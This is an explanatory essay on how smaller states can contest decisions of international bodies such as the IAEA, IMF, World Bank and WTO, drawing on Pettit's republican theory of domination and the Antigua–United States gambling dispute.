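# How smaller states can contest the decisions of international bodies, and what a frontier AI agency would need

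## What is recourse against an international body, and why would a smaller state need it?

International bodies are organisations that states set up, usually by treaty, to do things no state can easily do alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants, lending to governments in a currency crisis and settling trade disputes. Many of them also make decisions about particular states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report a country to the UN Security Council, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can withhold the next instalment of a loan. A powerful state can usually shape such a decision before the body makes it, but a smaller state often cannot. Here, a smaller state means any state with too little power to shape or block a body's decisions alone, whatever its population. When it cannot shape a decision beforehand, it depends on recourse, which is any procedure by which an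 affected party can get a decision reconsidered, reviewed or remedied.

Recourse against international bodies is a subject for both international law and political philosophy. Republican philosophers use "domination" to mean being subject to a power to interfere that one does not control, even if that power is never used. Proposals for an international agency that could limit, inspect or halt the most advanced AI development raise the question of recourse again, because most states would have little say in running the agency.

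### How states hand power to a body

States give international bodies power by treaty, and the terms can favour some states from the start. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and needed eighteen ratifications to take effect, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. By joining, a state also agrees to be bound by later amendments, even ones it opposes. An amendment binds every member once two-thirds of the members voting in the assembly approve it and two-thirds of all members accept it. A member that will not accept the amendment may withdraw.

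The IAEA usually inspects a state under a further agreement with that state. Belize, in its agreement, accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounts, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts this material to weapons.

In a typical international body, an assembly of all members meets rarely, a smaller board makes most decisions, and a permanent secretariat gathers the facts and writes the papers. In the IAEA's assembly, the General Conference, every member has one vote. The Conference elects part of the board, approves the budget and may discuss anything within the Statute, but on most matters it can only recommend. The Board of Governors carries out the Agency's functions, and the Director General heads the staff under the Board's control. Inspectors report any breach of a state's undertakings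 to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not comply, the Board can have assistance cut off and ask for the return of materials and equipment.

The gap between assembly and board is wider at the IMF. All the IMF's powers formally belong to its Board of Governors, where each of the 191 members has a seat, normally held by its finance minister or central bank governor. That board normally meets once a year and may delegate most of its powers. The Executive Board, which has 25 directors, meets several times a week and works largely from papers by the IMF's management and staff. Most members share a director with other countries. A finance minister who disagrees with a decision about their country may therefore be contesting a staff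 paper through a director who also represents several other governments.

### Why smaller states are exposed

Votes at the IMF follow members' quotas, the sums they commit to the Fund, which broadly reflect the size of their economies. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, puts the American share of votes at 16.49 percent. Major policy decisions need 85 percent, so the United States can veto them alone. In 2023 the governors approved an increase in quotas, but by December 2025 Congress had not authorised the American part, and the increase cannot take effect without it. The World Bank also weights its votes. Its *United States* page puts the American share in April 2026 at 16.05 percent at the Bank's main lending arm and 9.56 percent at the arm that lends to the poorest countries.

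A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power, though. Voting theorists measure power by counting a member's swings, which are the winning coalitions that would lose if it left. Suppose an invented body has three members with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. Three coalitions can win. The largest member has a swing in all three, and each of the others has a swing in only one. The largest member therefore has three of the five swings, or 60 percent of the power with 50 percent of the votes. The mismatch can also help small members, since the member with one vote has as much power as the member with 49. If the threshold were 100 votes, each member would have one swing and a third of the power.

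Leech's 2002 work on the IMF, reviewed in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), is consistent with this. The United States has a much larger share of the power than of the votes, and its power index falls steeply as the required majority rises. The 85 percent rule gives it a veto over major decisions but also makes it harder for any member, including the United States, to get one passed. This does little to help a borrower, because the Executive Board can approve or refuse an individual loan programme with half the votes.

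Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, point out, however, that low-income and lower-middle-income countries are overrepresented at the IMF and the World Bank compared with their share of world output. This is a fair reply to the claim that the weighting gives poor countries too few votes for the size of their economies. But these countries remain exposed, because a country can have more votes than its share of output would give it and still have far too few to block a decision.

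Each member of the IAEA's Board has one vote, but only some states get a seat. Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions is not represented among those ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects 22 more members for two-year terms. No member may keep any of 20 of these elected seats for two terms in a row, but the Statute sets no such limit for designated members. A state with a large nuclear industry can therefore sit on the Board year after year and help decide which other states count as advanced, while a state with one research reactor has to wait its turn for an elected seat.

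Smaller states may also depend on what the body provides. The IMF pays out its loans in stages, each after it has verified that the borrower has met the agreed conditions. In November 2025 it had 21 active programmes worth $115 billion. A government that disputes the IMF's reading of its accounts will usually need the next payment while it argues. It could end the dispute by leaving the IMF, but it would lose the payments. A well-placed vote would not solve this problem either, because the state would need the payments under any voting rule.

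### Three relations that are easy to confuse

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), members can bring complaints against one another. A small exporting state that thinks a large importer's tariff breaks the rules first asks for consultations. If sixty days of talks don't settle the dispute, it may ask for a panel, normally made up of three people who serve in a personal capacity. The WTO's members, sitting together as the Dispute Settlement Body, set up the panel and adopt its report. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* covers disputes between members and contains no procedure for a complaint against the WTO itself.

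Under nuclear safeguards, the inspected state's dispute is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) itself. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for safeguards agreements with states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gives the inspected state several ways to dispute what the agreement means or how the Agency applies it. The state can ask for consultations, or it can ask the Agency's Board to consider the question, and the Board must then invite it to take part in the discussion. If negotiation fails, either side can go to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. Neither side can stall by refusing to name its arbitrator, because the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one.

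The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993 so that people whom the Bank's projects might harm could "express their concerns and seek recourse", according to the Bank's *Report and Recommendations on the Inspection Panel’s Toolkit Review* (2020). Under rules adopted in March 2025, two or more people in the borrowing country may file a complaint alleging that the Bank broke its own policies and that the breach harms or threatens them (World Bank, 2025). The borrowing government is neither the complainant nor the accused, and the Panel must avoid appearing to investigate the government's performance.

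An Executive Director, a member of the Bank's board, may also ask for an investigation in special cases of serious violation. The rules tie this right to the directors' responsibility for seeing that the Bank follows its policies, and they give no such right to governments. On 8 June 2026, the boards of the World Bank Group approved a single mechanism to replace the Panel and the Group's other complaint offices (World Bank, 2026). The Panel and those offices will keep working under their existing rules in the meantime.

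Of these procedures, only the inspected state's challenge to the IAEA is recourse by a state against the body itself. When a smaller state wins at the WTO, it has used an international body against another government. The win is very little evidence of whether the state could have challenged the WTO itself.

### The legal vocabulary

Standing is the right to bring a complaint before a given forum. A single villager has no standing before the Inspection Panel, which hears complaints only from groups. Some forums also exclude certain defendants. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, decides lawsuits between states, known as contentious cases. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, notes that international organisations cannot be parties to these cases, so a state cannot sue an organisation there.

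A finding is a body's formal conclusion about facts or compliance, and it may fall well short of a conclusion of guilt. For example, the IAEA's Board can find that the Agency is unable to rule out a diversion of nuclear material, which concerns what the inspectors could establish. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but after making the finding it may report the state to the Security Council without proof that any material went missing. The model agreement also excludes this finding, and any action the Board takes based on it, from arbitration.

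A binding ruling obliges the parties to comply, while an advisory opinion states the law but doesn't oblige them to follow it unless they have agreed to. For example, under the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946), if the UN and a member state disagree about the convention, the legal question goes to the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which both must accept as decisive.

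A political organ may also have to adopt a ruling before it binds anyone, so the voting rule matters a great deal. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, adoption required a consensus, so the losing party could block the report against it. *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* (Palmeter and Mavroidis, 2012) describes how the WTO reversed this rule. Under its negative consensus rule, members adopt a report unless all those present agree to reject it, and the winner is unlikely to agree.

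The remedy is what the complainant gets at the end. A WTO panel recommends that the losing state bring its measure into line with the rules. If that state does not, it may offer compensation, and if the two sides can't agree on it, the winner can ask permission to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value. The World Bank's Inspection Panel reports on whether the Bank followed its own policies. The Bank's management then draws up an action plan, and the Executive Directors decide whether to approve it.

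Suspensive effect means that nobody carries out a contested decision until the challenge is over. At the WTO, a panel report does not take effect until any appeal ends, and the winner may not withdraw concessions until arbitrators have decided how much it may withdraw. The IAEA's model agreement has the opposite rule for urgent cases. If the Board decides that an action is essential and urgent for verifying that a state has not diverted nuclear material, it can call on the state to act without delay, even if the state has already started a dispute. The state may therefore have to let inspectors in before the dispute settles whether its objection was right.

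Immunity protects international organisations from national courts. The 1946 convention shields the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives its immunity in a particular case, and even a waiver does not allow a court to seize its property. The parallel convention for the UN's specialised agencies gives them the same protection. Immunity is usually justified as a way to keep an organisation independent, since the courts of any member state could otherwise try to steer it. In exchange, the 1946 convention requires the UN to provide some other way to settle contract disputes and similar private-law claims, but it contains no such general promise to a member state that objects to how the UN has used its public powers.

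Lawyers are still working out how to settle disputes to which international organisations are parties. On 29 May 2026, Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, presented twelve draft guidelines on the subject to the International Law Commission. A month earlier, Oyarzabal (2026) told the Commission that disputes between states and organisations are relatively rare, while disputes with private parties are far more common. He said the main difficulty was the conflict between organisations' immunity and private claimants' access to justice. It is unclear why disputes with states are rare. States may have few grievances against the bodies they belong to, settle them quietly, or have nowhere to take them.

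### The main channels

| Channel | Who may complain | Of whom | Who decides | What can be ordered | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO dispute settlement | A member | Another member | A panel; the members adopt its report | Bring the measure into line; failing that, the winner may withdraw equivalent concessions | The loser, by appealing to an Appellate Body that has no members |
| Hearing before the IAEA Board | The inspected state | The IAEA | The Board itself | Whatever the Board chooses to change | A majority of the Board |
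| Arbitration under an IAEA safeguards agreement | The inspected state or the IAEA | The other party | Three arbitrators | A decision that binds both | Neither party alone, but the Board's findings on non-diversion are outside its reach |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more affected people; in special cases an Executive Director | The World Bank | The Panel makes findings; the Executive Directors decide | An action plan for the Bank | The Executive Directors; the borrowing state can refuse site visits |
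| ICJ, contentious case | A state | Another state, never an organisation | The Court | A binding judgment | A respondent state that has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction |
| ICJ, advisory opinion | No state alone; an authorised organ must ask | Nobody; the Court answers a legal question | The Court | Nothing, unless the parties have agreed to accept the opinion as decisive | A majority in the organ that would have to ask |
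| National court | Anyone with a claim under national law | The organisation | A national judge | Nothing, unless the organisation waives immunity | The organisation |

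## What does the republican demand for contestability require?

A state can have a formal complaints procedure and still be at the mercy of the body it complains about. To tell when this is the case, we need an account of what a challenge is for, and republican political philosophy has a detailed one. Its best-known modern author is the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) presented the theory at full length as an alternative to the liberal and communitarian theories that dominated political philosophy. "Republican" here refers to a tradition of thought that runs from ancient Rome through the Renaissance to seventeenth-century England and revolutionary America, not to the US party.

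### Why a kind master still dominates

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, however benevolent the other may be. Many people instead think you are free if nobody interferes with you. On that view, a slave is free if his kind master lets him do as he pleases. Republicans think he is plainly unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow with impunity, so the slave has good reason to watch the master's moods and stay in his favour.

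*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) defines a person as free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has a power of arbitrary interference in it. Someone has that power if they can intentionally interfere with one of the options without the chooser's permission or control. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving or manipulating the chooser, and making a bluff threat.

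This makes freedom depend on what would happen as well as on what does. A free person must be safe from interference even if they wanted something else or the people around them turned hostile. Taken strictly, the definition would make everyone unfree, since any passer-by could push anyone else under a bus. Pettit avoids this by requiring only enough protection for people to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, which he calls the "eyeball test". Defenders of the older view reply that a master with such power will probably use it, and that this probability already reduces the slave's freedom. The two sides then disagree mainly about a master who is certain never to interfere. No state can be certain that an international body will never interfere, so the disagreement matters less here than in philosophy.

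Interference is not domination when the person interfered with controls it. In an example Pettit uses elsewhere, a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks the friend to return it only at a day's notice. That evening the drinker begs for the key and the friend refuses. The friend is interfering, but on the drinker's terms, and the drinker can end the arrangement by giving notice. If the friend could keep the key for good, or decide to lock up the food as well, the friend would be a kind of master.

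The same distinction explains how a state could coerce people without dominating them. Pettit argues that a benevolent despot or colonial government dominates its subjects even if it protects them well against one another, because it could start treating them badly whenever it chose. He calls this public domination, as opposed to private domination by other individuals or businesses. The state can't avoid it by doing what each citizen wants, because citizens disagree, or by following the majority, because that would leave permanent minorities, such as ethnic or religious ones, under an alien will. Pettit thinks the state should instead act only on terms that all citizens, or at least all who accept the others as equals, go along with imposing on it. These terms are shared standards, such as equality or freedom of speech, which emerge from long argument and compromise. Officials who depart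 from them must face opposition and dismissal.

People will still lose under such terms. In one of Pettit's examples, the government decides to build a prison in a neighbourhood. His "tough-luck test" is whether the residents have any reason to blame the decision on a hostile, indifferent or partial will. If they have none, they can treat it as bad luck, like a natural disaster. A government does not dominate people just by deciding against them. Likewise, a complaints procedure is not a sham just because many complainants lose.

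### What makes a decision contestable

In *Republicanism*, Pettit bases his account of democracy on the possibility of objecting, an idea known as contestatory democracy. On this account, decisions do not need everyone's prior consent, but the people they affect must be able to challenge them effectively. This requires a basis for the challenge, a channel for it and a forum that answers it. Silva, in *Participação como contestação*, sums up Pettit's idea of democracy as participation through contestation.

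In the prison example, the residents have a basis for a challenge only if the government bases its decision on reasons they can examine. If it says it chose the site because it is far from schools, they can measure the distance. If two parties traded the prison for a new road elsewhere, the residents can complain only that they had nothing to trade. Pettit therefore prefers decisions made through debate to those made through bargaining.

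The residents also need a channel that is open to people like them, such as a petition, a representative or a right to go to court. Then some forum has to assess the objection and respond. A popular vote is often a poor forum for this, since the rest of the city may be glad that the prison won't be near them. Pettit would send some objections to forums further from popular pressure, such as tribunals and parliamentary committees.

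Even an excellent right to object after the event can leave a ruler free to choose what to decide and to write the rules for deciding it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit demands that citizens share control of the government. Control, in his sense, requires both influence and direction. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel merely influences where the car goes. She would have control if the driver followed her instructions.

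The later book sets three conditions on this control. It must be individualised, with every citizen having an equal share in it. It must be unconditioned, which means it does not depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else. And it must be efficacious, or strong enough that those who lose can see their loss as tough luck.

Contestation still plays a large part in this later theory. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger of oligarchy* (2014) points out that bills of rights capture some of citizens' permanent common interests, and so give citizens a standard for judging decisions. It describes republican democracy as both a joint search for the common good and an ongoing conflict in which nobody should expect their opponents to disappear.

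### International bodies as possible dominators

Pettit extended the argument to relations between states in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). He assumed that the world would remain divided into states and asked what would keep them from being dominated by one another or by international bodies. In *Legitimate International Institutions*, he argued that international agencies can dominate the states they regulate, just as states can dominate individuals. Democratic control helps to make a state legitimate to its citizens, but it is much less clear what could make an agency legitimate to states.

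Pettit names the World Bank, the IMF and the WTO as possible dominators. Such a body has a power of arbitrary interference to the extent that it can remove or penalise a state's options, or deceive or threaten the state. For example, the IMF's staged loans give it an opportunity to threaten to withhold assistance unless a government adopts a policy it favours. Whether these loans amount to domination depends on how much control the borrower has over the Fund's use of that power.

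Pettit thinks that dominating a state is bad because it is bad for the citizens, not because dominating an organisation is bad in itself. If citizens control their government but an outside agency controls what the government may do, they only partly control the laws they live under. A state's claim to be free of domination therefore depends on its citizens' claim, and much of the later dispute about his theory is about this point.

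States join these bodies voluntarily, but that does not settle whether the bodies dominate them. Pettit distinguishes limits that a state endorses, for example by treaty, from limits that others impose on it, yet he still counts treaty bodies among the possible dominators. A state that signs up to a clear rule is like the drinker who hands over the key on stated terms. The IAEA's members have accepted something more open-ended, since later amendments can bind them against their will. Their right to leave gives them little control if leaving would mean losing something they badly need.

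Some restrictions do not reduce a state's freedom in the republican sense. People can expect protection only for choices that everyone can make at the same time, and Pettit thinks the same holds for states. He calls the protected choices of states their sovereign liberties. These exclude one-sidedly exploiting shared resources such as fish stocks, and interfering with other peoples except perhaps in retaliation. A state therefore can't claim to be dominated merely because an agency stops it from emptying a shared fishery. States would have to settle the full list of liberties through debate and compromise, and smaller states might well lose some of the arguments.

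For states, Pettit replaces the eyeball test with a "straight-talk test". Their representatives should be able to deal openly with one another and with international bodies, without any of them having to use "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant" or being entitled to speak as a master. He does not object to strategy in bargaining. He admits that this test is less vivid than the eyeball test. It is also hard to apply from outside, because a finance minister who praises the IMF in public may be frightened, polite or sincere.

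Pettit proposes several remedies for weaker states. International law should define and protect the sovereign liberties, and states may need resources to use them. Economically weak states may have to combine against stronger ones instead of relying only on international bodies, which the strong may unduly influence. Several states should give aid together under an international organisation, because a single donor could make the people it helps dependent on its goodwill. International organisations should identify standards that all their members can recognise, which he calls global public reasons, and keep their aims and procedures within those standards. When they intervene in a country, they should rely on standards that states already recognise rather than on disputed ideals.

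Most of these remedies work before a decision or in the background. Pettit says that international arrangements must give states "effective standing against arbitrary, external power", but he does not describe a procedure for one state to contest one decision. Coalitions can't reliably fill that gap. Many exporters may unite against a tariff that hurts them all, but a state disputing a finding about its own nuclear accounts may have no natural allies.

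### Five tests for a channel of recourse

We can measure contestability more specifically by turning Pettit's conditions into five tests of a procedure: access, standard, forum, effect and security. We reconstructed this list to compare international channels of recourse, and Pettit doesn't give one himself. To illustrate each test, suppose that a regional fisheries commission halves a small island state's quota.

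**Access requires that any member can complain alone, at a cost it can bear.** This combines Pettit's demand for a channel with his later demand that every party share in control. If the island needs a majority of members to put its complaint on the agenda, it can only petition the majority. A right to complain alone is also of little use if the case would cost more than the lost fish are worth. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore observe in *Domination and Global Political Justice* that people under domination often lack the status, voice or standing to challenge the institutions that govern them. Formal standing would give them only part of what they lack.

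**Is there a standard to measure the decision against?** This corresponds to the basis for a challenge. If the treaty ties quotas to a published estimate of the fish stock, the island can argue that the estimate is wrong, but it has almost nothing to argue about if the treaty allows whatever quota the commission considers appropriate. A precise rule may still be bad, especially if the largest fishing states wrote it. Pettit wants standards that all members can recognise, and this test cannot establish that a rule meets that requirement.

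The forum that hears an appeal needs to be independent of the body that made the decision, although the wording of the 1997 precondition requires only that the forum respond. A commission that hears an appeal against its own decision may be willing to correct a mistake, such as a misreading of the catch figures, but the hearing gives the island much less protection if the commission is hostile to it. The way judges get and keep their posts must also be independent of the commission, since a judge who needs its vote for reappointment has a reason to please it.

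**Effect** is the test of whether winning a challenge changes the decision, suspends it or brings compensation. The test follows from the difference between influence and control. A judge may agree with the island, but if the commission can ignore the judgment, the island has at most influence over the decision. Suspension can matter more than final victory, because the island's crews may have sold their boats by the time a judgment arrives. Compensation is weaker in one way, because the commission can still interfere if it is willing to pay. It still counts for something on Pettit's definition, because a power to interfere is greatest when using it costs nothing.

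A non-binding judgment might also work through reputation. Pettit expects states that show indifference to the ideal of free peoples to lose esteem, and with it some influence over other states. This is plausible for a state that cares about its standing, but he offers it as a presumption, and it needs checking in each case.

The **security** test is whether a strong member can disable the channel or punish its use. If an appeal works only while the strongest members tolerate it, the island still depends on their goodwill, as it would under a kind master. The WTO's dispute procedure, for example, remains in the treaty, but part of it has stopped working because the Appellate Body has no members. A large member could also punish the island outside the procedure, by accepting the judgment on the quota and then cutting its aid. No appeals procedure could rule that out completely.

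Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. An independent court is no help to a state that cannot bring a case before it, and easy access to a powerless committee may just waste the complainant's money. Security is probably the hardest test to judge from the record. If nobody has tried to disable a procedure, it may be very robust, or powerful members may never have lost a case they cared about. A lack of complaints is just as ambiguous, because members may be content or afraid to complain. Even a channel that passed all five tests might not satisfy Pettit's later demand for an equal share in control, if contestation cannot replace that share.

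### Disputes over the extension to states

*The Domination of States* (2016) challenges Pettit's view that only representative states have a valid claim against domination from outside. His view follows fairly naturally from his reason for objecting to external control, which is that it weakens citizens' control over their government. If citizens have no such control, it is hard to see what they lose. Protecting a dictatorship from an international body might even protect the dictator from the only authority able to restrain him.

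But people living under a dictatorship can also suffer from outside domination. A foreign power that controls their government is a second master, and may make it harder for them to bring the government under their own control later. Someone would also have to decide which governments are representative. If the international body decided, it could remove a troublesome state's right to complain by declaring it unrepresentative. These seem to be good reasons to give every member access to recourse, even if some governments have a weaker moral claim than others.

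Pettit's own position leaves some room for this. He uses one standard for whether a people may rebel and another for whether outsiders may intervene, and allows that a state could fail the first without failing the second. He also thinks authoritarian governments belong in the discussion, since most claim to speak for their people and others can hold them to that claim.

Another criticism concerns Pettit's claim that only agents, whether individuals or organisations, can dominate. Buckinx and colleagues point out that people can also suffer from structures that arise when many agents act separately, perhaps without intending the result. They cite a chapter by the philosopher Amy Allen, who takes up this problem in a critique of Pettit's model. For example, a country might need an IMF loan because the price of its main export has collapsed, investors have withdrawn and its neighbours have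 cut taxes to attract its factories. Nobody planned this combination of events, but it gives the Fund much of its power over the country.

Pettit does say that living under structures that make it easier for others to dominate you is a form of structural domination, and that removing the agent's power will often require changing the structure first. He also wants states to cooperate against corporations that play them off against one another over taxes and regulation. He and his critics still disagree about structures that harm people without giving any identifiable agent power over them. His critics count this as domination, while on his definition it is some other kind of misfortune or injustice.

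The criticism limits what the five tests can measure, because a channel of recourse can only change decisions that somebody has made. The country in the example could have a perfect right of appeal against the IMF and still need the loan just as badly. Its appeal might remove an unreasonable condition, but it would not restore the price of its exports.

The theory may also fit poorly with how international law works. Thomas (2015), in *"Globalising sovereignty"?*, tests Pettit's assumptions against the practice of international law and institutions, drawing mostly on international economic law, and asks how some of those assumptions might need revising. One weak point is the parallel between citizens and states. A citizen of a well-run state can usually take the government to a court whose jurisdiction it cannot refuse, but a state with a complaint against an international organisation usually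 has no such court.

Pettit expects common standards to emerge from long debate, but many international rules come from negotiations in which some parties had far more to offer or threaten than others. A smaller state that holds a body to its rules may therefore be enforcing a bargain it disliked. This is still better than having no rule, because the body cannot then go beyond the bargain whenever it suits a powerful member. Pettit acknowledges that the world falls far short of his ideal, and that for the foreseeable future we may have to aim for some threshold of approximation to it. He does not say where that threshold lies for an international body.

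### Standards that require less

Other theorists think an international body can be legitimate without giving states this much control. Lefkowitz, in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses the view that an institution's legitimacy depends on whether it helps its subjects act better on the reasons that already apply to them. An island with no fisheries scientists might manage its waters better by following the commission's quotas than by trusting its own estimates. On this view, it would then have a reason to defer to the commission even if it had no say in the quotas. Lefkowitz also considers global democracy as a standard. He denies that people should have a democratic say in global decisions simply because those decisions affect their interests, and thinks the main reason for giving them one is the present extent of interdependence across borders.

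The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a compromise in "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006). They require that democratic states continue to consent to the institution, and that it respect basic human rights, bring benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and broadly keep to its own procedures and stated goals. Because outsiders often can't tell whether it does these things, it must provide reliable information and allow outside groups, such as non-governmental organisations, to criticise it and contest the terms on which it is accountable. This contestation is mainly public and gradual, and it does not entitle the island to an independent judge who can suspend the cut in its quota.

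"Global administrative law" comes closer to meeting the five tests. Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart set out this research programme in "The Emergence of Global Administrative Law" (2005). They observed that many international bodies do work like that of national regulators, and studied how principles of administrative law could make them accountable. These principles include transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. The commission would have to publish its evidence, hear the island before deciding, explain the cut and let someone review it. This would cover much of the standard and forum tests and, with effective review, some of the effect test. But a body could adopt all these principles without changing who runs it, so they do not guarantee an equal share in control.

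The case for a lower standard is strongest where the alternative to an imperfect body is no body at all. Without a fisheries commission, the island would face the large fishing fleets on its own, and they might leave it with no fish. If smaller states refused to accept any institution that might dominate them, they could end up more exposed to stronger states. Pettit can accept this, since he thinks states can be free of domination only within an international order that protects them. But he would still deny that the benefits alone justify a lower standard. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, he considers theories that justify a state by its benefits or merits, and prefers those that require the state's will not to dominate its citizens. He argues that only the control-based version of these theories guarantees this.

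The practical difference is clearest in a well-run institution. Suppose the fisheries commission publishes its data, explains its decisions, has kept fish stocks healthy for twenty years and runs a fair review panel, but its three largest members can close the panel whenever they like. Buchanan and Keohane could reasonably call this commission legitimate. A republican would want the three members to lose that power, even if they had never threatened to use it.

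## Has WTO dispute settlement let smaller states win against larger ones?

The history of the WTO's dispute procedure somewhat resembles that of the imagined review panel. It gave binding rulings to members of every size for nearly 25 years, until one large member stopped part of it from working. The procedure judges states, not the WTO itself, so its record mainly shows whether a smaller state can hold a larger one to rules that both have accepted.

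Van den Bossche (2023), who once chaired the WTO's Appellate Body, thinks WTO dispute settlement often let members assert their legal rights against stronger economies. In *Can the WTO Dispute Settlement System Be Revived?*, he counts 618 disputes between 1995 and September 2023, a period in which the International Court of Justice delivered 90 judgments. Of the WTO's 164 members, 111 had taken part in a dispute by then, either as a party or as a third party, which is a member that joins a dispute between others to present its own view.

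### A complaint step by step

In March 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, complained that American laws kept its online gambling companies out of the US market. The country had built up the industry to reduce its dependence on tourism. The table lists each stage of the case, with dates from the Office of the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*.

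| Stage | What happens | Antigua against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments try to settle | Antigua asked for talks in March 2003 |
| Panel | Panellists hear the case and report | The members set up a panel in July 2003, and it reported in November 2004 |
| Appeal | Three of the Appellate Body's seven members review points of law | Both sides appealed in January 2005, and the Appellate Body reported in April |
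| Adoption | The members adopt the reports, which makes them binding | 20 April 2005 |
| Time to comply | The loser gets a "reasonable period", which an arbitrator sets if the two sides cannot agree | Until 3 April 2006 |
| Compliance review | The original panel, if available, checks what the loser has done | The panel found in March 2007 that the United States had not complied |
| Retaliation | If the loser objects to the winner's proposal, arbitrators set a limit | Antigua asked in June 2007, and the arbitrators decided in December |

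The whole process took four years and nine months, including more than four months when the panel waited while the two sides tried to settle.

Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the United States could have ended the case at the adoption stage by objecting. The WTO's negative consensus rule removed that veto. To stop adoption in April 2005, the United States would have had to persuade every other member, including Antigua, which had just won, to reject the reports. The same rule applies to setting up a panel and authorising retaliation, so a respondent can delay a case but cannot end it by objecting. For example, the members put off Antigua's first request for a panel in June 2003 but granted its second a month later.

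### What Antigua won

Antigua based its case on the General Agreement on Trade in Services, under which each member lists the services it promises to open to foreign suppliers. The American list included "Other Recreational Services (except sporting)". The panel decided that this covered gambling, and the Appellate Body agreed, though for different reasons. Three federal laws therefore broke the promise. Antigua had also challenged the laws of several American states, but the Appellate Body held that it had not made a basic case against them.

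The United States replied that it needed the federal laws to protect public morals and public order. The agreement allows this defence only if the member does not use such laws to discriminate unfairly. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary. The United States lost only because, given its Interstate Horseracing Act, it could not show that its ban on remote betting applied to American horse-race betting companies as well as foreign ones.

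This was a narrow victory, because winning a case about discrimination does not guarantee the winner any trade. The United States could have complied by letting Antiguan companies take bets on horse races, but it could also have stopped American companies from doing so. Antigua conceded that a ban on everyone might count as compliance, even though it would have brought Antigua no customers.

When the United States failed to comply, Antigua asked for permission to withdraw concessions worth $3.443 billion a year. In December 2007, the three arbitrators set the limit at $21 million, less than one percent of that. The figure depended heavily on how they thought the United States would have complied. Antigua assumed a fully open gambling market. Two of the arbitrators found this unreasonable because the United States had always defended its restrictions on moral grounds, and they assumed it would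 have opened only horse-race betting. The third disagreed, reasoning that the United States had had its chance to choose a way of complying, so Antigua could base its claim on any reasonable scenario, even one that gave a higher figure than others.

Even with a fully open market, Antigua's request for $3.443 billion would have been hard to defend. It was about twice the highest yearly revenue for Antigua's entire online gambling industry in the arbitrators' tables, $1.693 billion in 2002. The average yearly loss in the same tables, after an allowance for competition from other countries, was $164 million by one method and $128 million by another. A different majority might have awarded Antigua several times more than it got, but probably far less than it asked for.

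### Why Antigua's retaliation put so little pressure on the United States

Trade retaliation works by hurting exporters in the losing state, which gives them a reason to lobby their government to comply. The WTO limits it to the value of the trade the winner has lost. The limit keeps retaliation from becoming a punishment, but it also means that a small economy can usually do little harm, because it usually has little trade to lose. Searchlight (2016), in an article supporting Antigua, put Antigua's economy at about $1 billion and the American one at $17,947 billion. On those figures, $21 million is about 2 percent of Antigua's economy and one dollar in every 850,000 of the American one.

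Retaliating against American services would also have hurt Antigua. Under WTO rules, a winning country should retaliate first in the sector where the violation occurred, then in other sectors under the same agreement. It may retaliate under a different agreement only if this is not practicable or effective and the circumstances are serious enough. Antigua bought roughly $100 million of American services a year, so $21 million of retaliation would have fitted within that trade. But its main services imports were transport, travel and insurance. Restricting American suppliers of these could have raised costs for Antiguans and damaged tourism, with hardly any effect on the United States.

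The arbitrators therefore let Antigua seek permission to suspend American intellectual-property rights instead, including copyrights, trademarks and patents. They drew on a 2000 decision in a dispute over bananas between Ecuador and the European Communities, where the arbitrators had recognised that retaliation can hurt a weak complainant more than its opponent. Antigua might, for example, have let a local company sell copies of American films without paying the owners, up to the yearly limit. This would have given the American film industry a reason to complain to Washington without hurting Antiguan consumers.

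The suspension would have been hard to carry out, because someone would have had to work out what each suspended right was worth. The United States also warned that the scheme could lead to uncontrolled piracy. The arbitrators said they regretted that Antigua declined to tell them how it would stay within the limit. The WTO later authorised the suspension, according to an Antiguan government statement that CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, republished. But Antigua never found a way to use the authorisation, which Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, attributes to the imbalance of power between the two countries.

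Antigua's prime minister, Gaston Browne, told the UN General Assembly in 2018 that the WTO could not enforce its rulings. WIC News' *Browne* (2018) describes his country as still waiting for billions of dollars in damages. The arbitrators had capped Antigua's retaliation at $21 million a year rather than awarding damages. At that rate, the total would take nearly 48 years to reach $1 billion.

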